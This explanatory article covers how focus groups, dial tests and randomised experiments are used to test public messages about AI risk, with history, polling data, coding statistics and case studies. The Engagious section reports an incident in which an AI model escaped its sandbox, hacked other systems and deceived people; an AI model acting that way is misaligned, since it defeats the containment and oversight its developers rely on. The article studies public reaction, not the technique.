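# Focus groups and message testing on AI risk

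## What it means to test a message about AI risk

Message testing means trying out a wording on a small number of people before showing it to many. Advertisers, health agencies and political campaigns have done it for decades. More recently, people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence, and people who want them to hold off, have begun testing claims about AI's dangers. Some of those claims concern proximate harms, meaning those that people can already see or expect soon, such as job loss or harm to children. Others concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity.

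A campaigner might want to know whether this message works: "AI companies are building systems they cannot control, and the law should make them pass independent safety checks." They could start with a focus group, a moderated discussion among roughly six to ten recruited people, held to learn how they understand and talk about a subject. The sociologist David Morgan's definition, quoted in Tadajewski's *Focus Groups*, emphasises "group interaction": participants react to one another as well as to the moderator. The discussion reveals their vocabulary, associations and objections. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in groups on data centres call the buildings "soulless", according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Some were not persuaded when they heard that data centres power GPS and Netflix. They replied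 that those services already worked, so why build more? A pollster writing a list of answers to tick would probably not have thought of that objection. But focus groups include too few people to show how common a view is.

The campaigner could also put the message in a survey with a dozen others and have a thousand people rank them. A common way to do this is MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets, and their choices together produce a ranking. This measures perceived effectiveness, or how persuasive people say a message is. The message that ranks above the others may not have changed anyone's mind, since people can easily pick a statement they already agreed with.

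A campaigner needs an experiment to measure a message's actual effectiveness, which is how much it changes belief, attitude or behaviour. In a randomised message test, the researcher randomly assigns people to read the message or to join a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one, and then asks everybody the same questions. Suppose 1,000 people read the message and 68% of them favour compulsory safety checks, against 64% of another 1,000 who read about gardening. The estimated effect is four points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so the message may have done very little. Without the control group, the campaigner would have had only the 68%, and would probably have taken it as a sign that the message worked. This mistake is especially easy to make with AI because so many people agree before they read the message. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead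 Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), a round-up of polls, includes a Quinnipiac University survey from September 2026 in which 91% of American adults called AI guardrails important.

Ranking messages and testing them in an experiment can give opposite results. People may rank a message highly because it repeats what they already believe, even though reading it doesn't change their views, and they may give a low rank to an unfamiliar argument that does change them.

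Competing messages about the same policy differ mainly in their frame, which is the aspect of the issue they put first and the words they use for it. A call for AI safety checks can open with a teenager's chatbot, a paralegal's job or human extinction, and end with the same demand. Campaigners also differ in what they hope to change. Some want to change a belief, some want to raise the issue's salience (how high the public ranks it among the problems that matter), and others want mobilisation, which means getting people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message that achieves one of these aims can fail to achieve the others.

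### From wartime radio to election campaigns

Ranking is an older technique than group discussion. Early in the twentieth century, applied psychologists had people arrange advertisements and other items in an "order of merit". According to Tadajewski, they recognised that these rankings revealed little about why people preferred one item to another. Group discussion developed largely as a way to learn those reasons.

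*Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups* (Morgan, 2021) dates the basic format to 23 November 1941. That evening the sociologist Robert Merton had supper with his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld, whom the US government had commissioned to find out how people responded to morale-building broadcasts. They then went to a studio where listeners pressed a green button when they liked what they heard and a red one when they did not, while a machine added up the presses and plotted them as curves. (In a modern dial test, participants similarly rate a message as they hear it, using a dial or slider.) The curves showed where a broadcast lost its audience but not why, so an interviewer questioned the group afterwards. Merton thought the interviewer was steering people towards answers and passed Lazarsfeld notes saying so. Lazarsfeld asked him to interview the next group.

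In 1946, Merton and Patricia Kendall published the procedure as the "focused interview". The researcher first analyses the film or broadcast and forms hypotheses about its effects, then interviews people who have seen or heard it, alone or in groups. The interviewer listens more than they talk and presses for specifics. If a listener calls a programme "unpleasant", the interviewer has to find out what the listener means by the word and what memories or feelings they associate with it. A survey can then extend the findings to a larger population.

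Merton's obituary in the New York Times called him the father of the focus group. Tadajewski disputes this and gives priority to Herta Herzog, Lazarsfeld's wife at the time, who began conducting individual and group interviews in 1933 and continued them at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson from 1943. The sociologist Emory Bogardus had already described a form of group interview in 1926.

Morgan estimates that from 1965 to about 1985, hardly anyone outside market research used focus groups. Lazarsfeld's students and coworkers had established the method in that field, and political consultants and lawyers picked it up from marketers. Social scientists, including health and education researchers, returned to it in the 1980s, some of them thinking it was new.

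Merton did not much like what had become of the focus group. He wrote in 1987 that his wartime team had used groups as "sources of new ideas and new hypotheses", which then had to be checked with further survey research. *Focus group research*, a presentation in the library of the market-research association ESOMAR, describes him late in life attacking the industry for abusing the method. Morgan considers Merton's rule about follow-up surveys old-fashioned, because scholars now accept that qualitative results have value of their own. He also grants that Merton's specific worry was about "the extent and distribution" of responses, and on that point the rule holds up well. A campaigner can use a focus group to learn what people understand by the word "superintelligence", but she will need a survey to learn how many people understand it that way.

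### Wide concern, low priority

As late as April 2023 it was hard to find anyone applying these methods to AI risk. In *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, Yanni (2023) asked other advocates online and listed things worth measuring, including whether people remember a message, whether they like it and whether it gets them to act. The replies offered few leads. One suggested a maker of educational videos, who had presumably learned something from making them, and a test of reading materials on machine-learning researchers rather than the general public. Another mentioned the Existential Risk Observatory, a group based in the Netherlands.

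Polls show that Americans are worried about AI, which gives advocates a reason to look more closely at public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of U.S. adults said they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% said they feel more excited than concerned (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026), 57% of voters said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

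Yet few people rank AI among their top issues, and the more a question forces them to choose, the fewer pick it. In a March 2026 poll by Fox News (2026) that asked voters to rate issues one at a time, 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 86% about inflation. In an AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes reported in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections, adults could name several issues as among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI while 85% included the economy. When voters could choose only two top issues, 6% chose AI. According to Buchanan, speaking at the webinar that Mills covered, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in Cygnal's post-election polling, at 1%. These polls used different samples and questions, so the falling numbers are not a trend, but they do show how easily a campaigner on either side can find a poll that suits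 them.

The 6% comes from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a survey of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% of all respondents said so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% both expected extinction and prioritized AI, so most of the 6% who prioritized AI did so because of something else about the technology.

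One explanation is that people think the danger is to others rather than to themselves. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 for the website Clearer Thinking. In it, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effect on society, but only 35% about its effect on their own lives. About 43% worried more for society than for themselves, and 2.4% worried more for themselves. Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. The local votes of November 2026 fit this explanation. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests, although almost nobody based their vote on AI in the same election. However, voters were also concerned about electricity bills and water use.

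Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that when an issue has low salience, meaning the public does not rank it highly, elites and institutions settle the policy, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology industry. If they are right, supporters of regulation would gain little from further raising agreement with guardrails, but a good deal from making AI a higher priority for the public.

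Advocates disagree about whether to state the worst case outright. The Center for AI Safety did so in its 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" does so more bluntly. Trippenbach and colleagues think this approach fails. They say people shy away from reminders of death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, and struggle to care about events unlike anything they have experienced. Roughly 60% of the public express concern about losing control of AI, but no mass movement has followed. They advise leading with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their own message test, where existential risk did worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a compromise, a message that begins with present problems and ends with future catastrophe.

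The missing movement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most issues never produce one, whatever their frame, and Pew's figure for general concern did rise by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, came into wide use between those two readings, and prominent warnings about extinction appeared in the same months, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that people roused by everyday harms will create demand for structural measures against AI risk in general. A larger difficulty is that these people might instead demand retraining schemes and age limits, and lose interest once they get them. Ranking themes can't settle this, but an experiment could if it measured whether a message about jobs raises support for measures aimed at catastrophe.

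### Who runs the tests, and who sees the results

Advocacy groups commission much of the public work on message testing. The Seismic Foundation, for instance, ran its test with the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Framing institutes such as the FrameWorks Institute study how people reason about a subject and advise charities on wording. Academics and research non-profits run experiments, including a trial of AI messages by the non-profit Social Change Lab.

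Party pollsters test messages to win elections. Blue Rose Research works for Democrats, and Cygnal works for Republicans. *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), from the Democrats' House campaign committee (DCCC), praises Blue Rose's survey experiments on real messages and advertisements as the most realistic estimates available, but the committee is a client of the firm. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, works on behalf of the AI industry. It announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. That could pay for a great deal of testing, and the network is not obliged to share the results with anyone.

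Campaigns keep much of their message testing private because publishing their best line would hand it to the opposition. Outsiders often learn the results by accident. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the Democratic super PAC Future Forward measured which advertisements worked best in a 2025 California ballot campaign unrelated to AI. The public learned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had outscored Governor Gavin Newsom only because a reporter obtained the document. Campaign insiders also guess at results they haven't seen. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in a webinar that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance but said he had not seen their internal polling.

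The results that sponsors do release reflect the purpose of the research. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) published a report on AI and the cost of living, which ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other over the year. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, called the report a party messaging document, citing a last slide about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". That criticism does not make the numbers wrong, and a propagandist is unlikely to have invented a rank as low as 29th. But the choice of measure affects which messages appear to work. A message that made Republicans and Democrats equally worried about AI without changing their votes would score zero on support for Democrats.

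Selecting the top-scoring messages also introduces error, even when everyone involved is honest. Blue Rose Research's memo *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) follows the usual practice. The firm tested 21 messages on 5,474 people and led with the top performers. If 21 equally good messages about AI were each read by 250 people, about half of whom then agreed with the policy, chance alone would scatter the results with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The highest result would, on average, be about six points above its true value. If the sponsor published only that result, outsiders would think the message was unusually persuasive when its lead was due to chance. A fresh test of the winner would correct the figure, provided the sponsor ran it and released that result too.

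## How a focus group is designed, run and analysed

When campaigners rank a set of 21 messages, much of the wording comes from earlier focus groups. Suppose a campaign wants to improve the earlier example, the message that AI companies are building "systems they cannot control" and should have to pass "independent safety checks". The message, the campaign, the participants and their remarks are all invented.

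### Choosing the question and the people

Eight people in a focus group can explain what they take a phrase such as "cannot control" to mean, and the campaign can use their answers to redraft, but they cannot establish whether the message works. *Communication Research Methods*, a chapter in the US National Cancer Institute's 2002 handbook for health campaigns, tells planners to decide what they want to learn and how they will use it before writing any questions. It calls pretesting diagnostic. A group can show what needs fixing in a draft, but the draft's success also depends on how often people see it and what competing messages they hear.

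A recruiter then telephones candidates one to three weeks ahead with a short screening questionnaire. According to *Communication Research Methods*, the questionnaire should exclude market researchers, experts on the subject, people who know one another, and people who have sat in many groups before and may monopolise the discussion. For the invented message, the recruiter would turn away both an engineer at an AI company and a volunteer for a group that wants AI development paused, because they would arrive with rehearsed arguments and the others might defer to them. The questionnaire should also not reveal the subject, because people who know it in advance may read up on it. Recruiters usually invite two or three more people than they need, then pay the spares and send them home.

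Researchers next decide whom to group together. The institute recommends separate groups wherever sex, age, race or education might make people hold back. Teenage girls, in its example, will discuss sex more comfortably without boys in the room. Avery, Kalaji and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, separated boys from girls for this reason. They put adult men and women together but grouped them by whether they smoked, had switched to e-cigarettes or used both.

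Campaigners often sort by ideology as well. Engagious ran separate AI sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. A conservative who is uneasy about AI may not say so if a liberal in the group has just demanded more regulation. Separate groups also make comparison easier. If a phrase appeals to all four groups, it is a candidate for an advertisement aimed at the general public. But the campaign doesn't hear how people of different parties argue about the message when they discuss it together, as they might at work or over dinner.

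### Running the session

A session lasts one to two hours. With up to ten people, each gets about ten minutes to talk, so the moderator needs a guide that divides up the time. Guides usually move from the general to the particular. The Compass for SBC's *Sample Focus Group Moderator's Guide*, taken from the same handbook, starts with an introduction and a warm-up, then covers what people believe and want to know, and then introduces the draft material. The order matters because once people have read "cannot control", they will start using the phrase themselves, and the campaign can no longer find out which words they would have chosen.

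A two-hour guide for the invented message might look like this:

| Minutes | What the moderator does | Invented wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Explains the recording and the observers, and invites disagreement | "There are no right answers, and I didn't write anything you'll see tonight." |
| 10–20 | Warms the group up | "Tell us your first name and the last time you came across AI." |
| 20–45 | Opens the subject without showing the message | "What comes to mind when you hear 'artificial intelligence'? What do you hope for or worry about, if anything?" |
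| 45–55 | Reads the message aloud twice while people write in silence | "Put this in your own words. Underline what you like, and circle anything that bothers or confuses you." |
| 55–80 | Discusses the message phrase by phrase | "What did you circle? What does 'cannot control' bring to mind? Who would carry out an 'independent' check?" |
| 80–95 | Hands out two other openings, has people rank all three on paper, then discusses them | "AI companies don't fully understand what they sell." "AI companies mark their own homework." |
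| 95–110 | Reads an opposing message | "Safety laws would slow American companies down and let China take the lead. What do you make of that?" |
| 110–120 | Asks the observers' questions and closes | "If you told someone at home about this tonight, what would you say?" |

People write before they talk because the first confident speaker can sway the others. The sheets record what each person thought beforehand. If five people circled "cannot control" and only one mentions it aloud, the moderator can ask about it. Researchers also use private sheets for awkward facts. In *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels*, before the discussion began, participants wrote down how much they smoked. In *Extending health messaging to the consumption experience*, another study of cigarette warnings, the researchers told people that their views might differ and that they should not let anyone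 in the room influence them. That instruction is sensible, but it probably protects against influence less well than having people write first.

During the discussion the moderator asks follow-up questions, or probes, without approving, objecting or suggesting an answer. If a participant calls the invented message "a bit much", the moderator can ask "What about it is a bit much?" The participant might then say that he doubts the claim, dislikes the tone or thinks compulsory checks go too far, and each of those calls for a different edit. Asking "Do you mean it exaggerates?" would suggest an answer. Avery's team went further and never asked about fear, although they were studying it, so participants always raised it themselves. The drawback is that some frightened people may not have mentioned it.

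The moderator records the session, and members of the research team watch from behind a one-way mirror or listen in. They can send in notes, or the moderator can step out near the end to collect their questions. Telephone and online groups reach people in small towns and may help participants speak more frankly, but researchers see less of their body language, or none.

Unlike a survey questionnaire, the discussion guide can change between sessions. *Smokers' and E-Cigarette Users' Perceptions about E-Cigarette Warning Statements* changed the wording of two statements for its last two groups. The protocol for *The Flourishing Child*, a trial of a parenting tool, includes a pause after two groups so the team can amend the questions before running two more.

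### Reading a dial test

When the message is a speech or a video, consultants often hand out dials, which descend from the push-button machine that Merton watched in 1941. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, describes later versions with a scale of 9 or 100 points and a neutral midpoint. Dialsmith, which sells the best-known system, also has an online version with an on-screen slider. Its software records the slider's position every second, averages the positions and draws the average as a line over the video. Each subgroup can have its own line. HuffPost described CNN's debate broadcasts, in which a green line for men and a yellow one for women rose above or fell below a neutral baseline.

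An analyst reads the line alongside a script marked with times. If the line climbs just after the speaker says "independent safety checks", those words are the likely cause. People need a moment to hear a phrase and turn the dial, so the analyst has to look slightly earlier in the script than the peak.

The average can hide differences between participants. Suppose eight people have their dials at 50 on a 100-point scale. If three of them turn to 90 at "independent safety checks" and the other five don't move, the average rises to 65. It would rise by the same amount if all eight turned up by 15 points, so the average doesn't show whether the phrase appealed strongly to a few people or mildly to everyone. Some software also shows individual responses. In itracks' product, observers see a coloured dot for each person as well as the average line, according to the company's help page *What is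 Dial Testing?*.

A peak also depends on what the moderator told people to rate. If they are told to turn the dial up for what they like, a woman may turn it down at "systems they cannot control" because she finds the prospect horrible, or because she thinks it is nonsense. The campaign would keep the phrase if she were horrified and perhaps cut it if she thought it was nonsense. This makes dials harder to use for warnings than for promises. Mitchell quotes the researcher John Baggaley, who cautioned in 1987 that peaks and troughs invite instant interpretations that may be "quite invalid". Baggaley once had to stop a television producer from sacking a presenter whose appearances had drawn low ratings, though viewers can dislike looking at a presenter and still learn from him.

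Baggaley also warned that nobody knew much about how to tell a meaningful shift in the line from a random one, and that the order of the material affected the scores. In one study he cited, advertisements at the start of a sequence almost always scored higher than those shown later. A campaign with several scripts can at least rotate their order from group to group.

The discussion afterwards can clear up some of this. According to JMU (2016), the political communication researcher Dan Schill and his colleague Rita Kirk ran dial groups for CNN and looked into why undecided voters had turned their dials up or down. Participants in a message test should not see the audience line while they are rating. Mitchell recounts an experiment in which psychologists showed people a recording of the 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale with a fake audience line added. People whose line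 favoured Reagan rated his performance more than 15 points above Mondale's, while those whose line favoured Mondale rated Reagan's more than 20 points below.

Dial groups are often larger than ordinary focus groups but still small. In *GOP focus group shows increasing approval for primary field*, Foreman watched 21 likely Republican voters turn their dials during a CNN debate, and Mitchell mentions a CNN group of 39 undecided voters in 2012. Schill and Kirk fairly defend the method by saying that critics mistake a dial group for an opinion poll, but the people who present the results make the same mistake. One CNN journalist called the network's group a "microcosm" of society, and pollster Frank Luntz's firm advertised that its instant-response research "guarantees perfection".

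### From transcript to findings

After the sessions, the researchers have the recordings transcribed and mark each remark with one or more codes, short labels for the ideas in it. A codebook lists the codes. In the codebook for *What Influences Saturation?* (Hennink, Kaiser and Weber, 2019), each entry had a name, a definition, instructions for use and an example from the transcripts. Some codes come from the moderator's guide and others from points participants raise unprompted. For the invented message, the campaign might have planned a code for "trust in companies" and then added one for "who pays for the checks?" because three people asked.

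Two people often code the same transcript separately to see whether they read it the same way. The simplest measure is the percentage of remarks on which they agree, but two coders who chose labels at random would agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of remarks on which the coders agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder used each label. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

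In a hypothetical example, two coders judge whether each of 100 remarks about the invented message expresses distrust of AI companies. Both say yes to 20 remarks and no to 65. Coder A alone says yes to 5, and coder B alone to 10. They agree on 85 remarks, so Pₒ is 0.85. Coder A says yes 25 times in all and coder B 30 times. At those rates, they would both say yes by chance to 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the remarks and both say no to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so Pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

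Standards differ on whether 0.63 is good enough. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, cites one scale that counts it as "substantial" and other guidelines that require at least 0.8. McHugh, writing about clinical research, puts little confidence in anything below 0.60. McHugh's formula for the margin of error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.80 in this example, so 100 remarks are too few to establish whether the coders agree well enough.

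Kappa can also be low when a code is rare. Suppose each coder finds five remarks about China among the 100, but only two are the same. The coders agree 94% of the time, mostly because of the 92 remarks that neither coded, and kappa is only about 0.37. McHugh gives a real case from laboratory testing with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and recommends reporting both figures.

Two coders can agree closely and both be wrong. Halpin points out that they may share a prejudice, and that when they meet to settle their differences, one may give way because the other is more senior or more stubborn. Two campaign workers who both want stricter AI laws could reach a kappa of 0.9 while reading support for regulation into remarks that don't express it. Halpin considers the statistic useful when outsiders should be able to apply the codebook and get the same results, but says it can create an illusion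 of rigour when it shows only that the people who wrote the codebook agree with one another.

Analysts can check a finding by looking for remarks that contradict it, which researchers call negative case analysis. If the campaign concludes that people want independent checks, an analyst goes back through the transcripts for anyone who doesn't. She might find a man who said that the inspectors would all come from the industry anyway, and a woman who underlined "safety checks" on her sheet but later said that a warning label would be enough. Two remarks don't prove anything about the public, but they suggest that "independent" needs explaining and that some of the apparent support is for any action at all. In *Communication Research Methods*, the National Cancer Institute tells analysts to keep divergent comments and to avoid statements such as "75 percent of participants preferred concept A".

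### How many groups are enough

The reason researchers usually give for stopping is that new groups yield nothing new, which they call saturation. But Carlsen and Glenton (2011), in *What about N?*, looked at 220 focus-group studies and found that 183 gave no reason for the number of groups. Saturation is also hard to plan around, since researchers can't recognise it until the groups are under way, by which time the budget is fixed.

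*How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017) analysed 40 focus groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, discussed how they looked after their health, and noted when each theme first appeared. The first group produced 64% of the themes, the first three 84% and the first six 90%. Shuffling the order of the groups made little difference. *Riddle me this*, a summary from FHI 360, the research institute behind the study, recommends three to six groups for each sub-population of interest.

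Hennink and colleagues analysed ten focus groups of South Asian adults in Atlanta, which were divided by age and sex and held to plan a diabetes prevention programme. The first group produced 60% of the 50 codes, the first four produced 94%, and no new codes appeared after the sixth. The researchers also traced a selection of codes through all ten groups to find when they had stopped learning anything new about each one. For most codes, this took at least five groups. It also took five groups to hear from younger men, older men, younger women and older women. The groups soon stopped adding anything new on simple topics such as the taste of healthy food. Abstract topics took longer, and the groups were still adding new material on "cultural expectations" at the end.

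They advise holding two groups for each kind of participant, so a study that separates people only by sex needs four groups, and one that separates them by sex and age needs eight. A campaign that divides people by sex and ideology, as Engagious did, would also need eight groups for each version of its script.

In both studies, 90% of themes means 90% of those the researchers found in that set of groups. An objection that nobody raised in any of the 40 groups is not in the total. The result also depends on who does the coding. Hennink's team concede that a researcher who splits ideas finely may get a different curve from one who lumps them together. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject fixing sample sizes this way for thematic analysis, the search for patterns of meaning in what people say. Both sets of groups were also about health. People have long experience of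 food and doctors but may have fewer settled views about uncontrollable AI, so it's hard to know whether the numbers apply to groups about AI risk.

Neither study measured how common an opinion is. A theme counted as found once it came up, whether one participant mentioned it or the whole group did. In Hennink's data, it took five groups before nothing new emerged about some codes, including some that only about nine people discussed and others that about 51 people discussed.

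### Testing health warnings and campaign scripts

Health researchers use focus groups to check whether people understand a warning and what else it brings to mind. Avery and colleagues collected e-cigarette warnings from health bodies' public statements and analysed reactions to 17 of them, about toxic ingredients, health effects, brain development, addiction and unknown risks. A commercial firm ran 16 online groups, half with young people and half with adults. Each group saw eight randomly chosen warnings, including at least one on each theme, and heard them read aloud. Warnings on every theme except addiction led some adults to talk, without prompting, about quitting or otherwise avoiding the harm. Young people were more sceptical, and often reacted in ways that eased their fear without reducing the danger. The researchers also noticed that some warnings might discourage smokers from switching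 to e-cigarettes, which are less harmful than cigarettes. A survey measuring only how persuasive each warning was would probably have missed this risk.

Choosing the warnings at random reduced the chance that one would look good only because the friendliest groups had seen it. But this was not a randomised message test, because everyone saw several warnings and heard what the rest of the group thought of them, and there was no control group.

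Political consultants use similar sessions to find wording that pleases the people their client needs. Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* describes how the consultancy made a deliberately rough advertisement about American manufacturing to look for language and images that would appeal to both MAGA and non-MAGA voters. The firm combined dial tests with other opinion research and used AI to help analyse the responses. The account also advertises the firm's services, so it is better evidence of how consultants work than of how well the method works.

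Engagious followed the usual cycle of testing, rewriting and testing again. It held its first sessions on 28 and 29 July 2026, replaced arguments that hadn't worked, and tested the new script on 13 and 20 August. It also played participants a script in favour of rapid AI development, and its client learned which of the other side's claims they believed. This cycle removes bad lines quickly. But a consultant who changes several lines between rounds can't tell which change helped, and if the second round also has new participants, the results may have improved only because they were easier to please.

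## What focus groups on AI risk have reported

Engagious made at least three changes to its script about AI risk between July and August 2026. It replaced warnings from technology executives with an account of a real incident, called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying it makes people "dumber", and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Many of the August participants found a catastrophe plausible. British groups had been much more skeptical of the same idea that April. An American framing institute has looked for words that make people less afraid of AI, because it thinks fear distracts them from rules they could demand now.

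### Making a catastrophe plausible

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Engagious' summary, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers the July groups took for fearmongering now seemed real.

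The incident may well be the reason, but the other changes could have helped. Someone already thinking of *Terminator* has less to object to if the speaker mentions Hollywood first. The August participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious suspects that the script prompted them to. The firm's summary omits the number of participants, the sponsor and the dial scores, so outsiders can't check how large the effect was.

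The client may not have needed the effect. In July, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres. A campaign for those measures could leave catastrophe out. The incident would matter more to a campaign for something drastic, such as a halt to developing more powerful systems, which Engagious did not list.

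The British evidence comes from *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by the research firm Diffusion, which combines five focus groups with a dial test of 2,911 adults. In the dial test, an online survey run in late 2025, participants moved a slider as they listened to five recorded messages. The slider started at 50 on a 100-point scale. One message called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now against "runaway risks". Ten seconds in, its average was 53.9, while each of the others was above 61. It also finished lowest, at 66.1.

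The focus groups followed in April 2026, with 48 people who each received £50 for a two-hour video call. Four groups each consisted of people with similar views on AI, and the fifth consisted of women in marginal Labour seats who were thinking of abandoning the party. One participant called losing control of AI "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss about Y2K. Another said you could just "pull the plug out and it's gone". Diffusion concludes that people actively reject the framing of AI as an existential risk.

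That conclusion is too strong. The three dismissive participants Diffusion quotes were all in the same group. Survey respondents also gave each message a considered rating after it ended, and the runaway-risk message beat one about innovation and growth, which came last at 67.1. Alarmed Populists, Diffusion's name for the fifth of the public who worry most about AI and hardly trust the government, gave the runaway-risk message 77. In a separate question, an argument for regulation based on an AI takeover did slightly better among the most populist respondents than one based on wealth. People may need longer than a dial test allows to take in an unfamiliar danger. Diffusion accepts that the message does better once people have thought about it, but considers its slow start a serious limitation in politics.

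Diffusion advises campaigners to introduce distant risks by starting with something concrete in the present, such as a data centre planned for the listener's town. The Hugging Face incident is also concrete and recent, so the British results and Engagious' conflict less than they first appear to.

Americans had raised some of the same objections three years earlier. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans on an online panel whether they agreed, and why. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the written answers of the 342 who disagreed under headings, and one answer could count under several.

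| Objection to the 2023 statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those who put other problems first were objecting to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." People who object to the comparison might still want strict rules for AI. Younger people made this objection more often than older people (43% compared with 28%), and many answers mentioned climate change. Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, so a campaign that answers their objections might not change their minds.

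The answers also date from 2023. One respondent thought the danger was far off because Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. A real incident would be good evidence against the view that AI was no threat yet, but it wouldn't do much to change the priorities of someone who believed in the threat and still cared more about the climate.

### Calming the fear instead

The FrameWorks Institute had nearly the opposite goal from Engagious. Its brief, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is for advocates who want people to see AI as a tool that humans build from biased data and that can treat poor and minority communities unfairly. The institute considers it a misconception that AI is an intelligent being that threatens humanity, and it looked for wording to correct it.

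The research began with a test of AI definitions, described in the methods supplement that the FrameWorks Institute published under the same title. First, 250 people from an online panel said what they thought AI was. Some described computation, and others a sentient, autonomous entity. They rated nine statements, such as "AI can do everything that humans can", then read one of five randomly assigned definitions and rated the statements again. Understanding improved on average, and 21% of people said that theirs had changed. The two most effective definitions were a plain one, which called AI a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one which added that AI lacks human awareness or consciousness.

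The pilot had no control group, since everyone read a definition. Some people may have changed their answers because they were seeing the questions a second time or had worked out what the researchers wanted. The institute also treats the belief that AI is developing consciousness as an error, although philosophers and scientists still argue about it.

In August 2023 the institute held six "peer discourse sessions", its name for focus groups that show how people use a frame when they talk to one another. Each had six participants and lasted two hours. The researchers tested definitions, four values (fairness, civil rights, justice and human rights) and explanations of how AI can harm people through health insurance, policing and child welfare. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". They seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious,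 and began to talk about it as something people can control.

They may have been reassured for a bad reason. A system doesn't need to be conscious to break out of a test environment or hack a company. Some of the people who rejected the extinction statement had reasoned the same way, saying that AI could not be dangerous because it had no feelings. The institute worries instead that people who hear that AI is unlike a human may decide that it is free of human error and bias. It tells advocates to add the line about consciousness only after the plain definition, and to explain bias as well. The sessions took place three years before Engagious' groups heard about Hugging Face, and people who knew of that incident might be harder to reassure.

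The institute's three surveys are better evidence, because they were experiments with a control group. A total of 7,867 Americans either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. A definition alone did not lead people to see that AI can be biased. Explaining how data go into a system and results come out weakened the belief that AI is unbiased, and describing the people involved at each stage weakened the belief that it runs without humans. The supplement is inconsistent about the order of the work, because it dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023 but also says that findings from the August 2023 sessions helped decide which frames to include in them.

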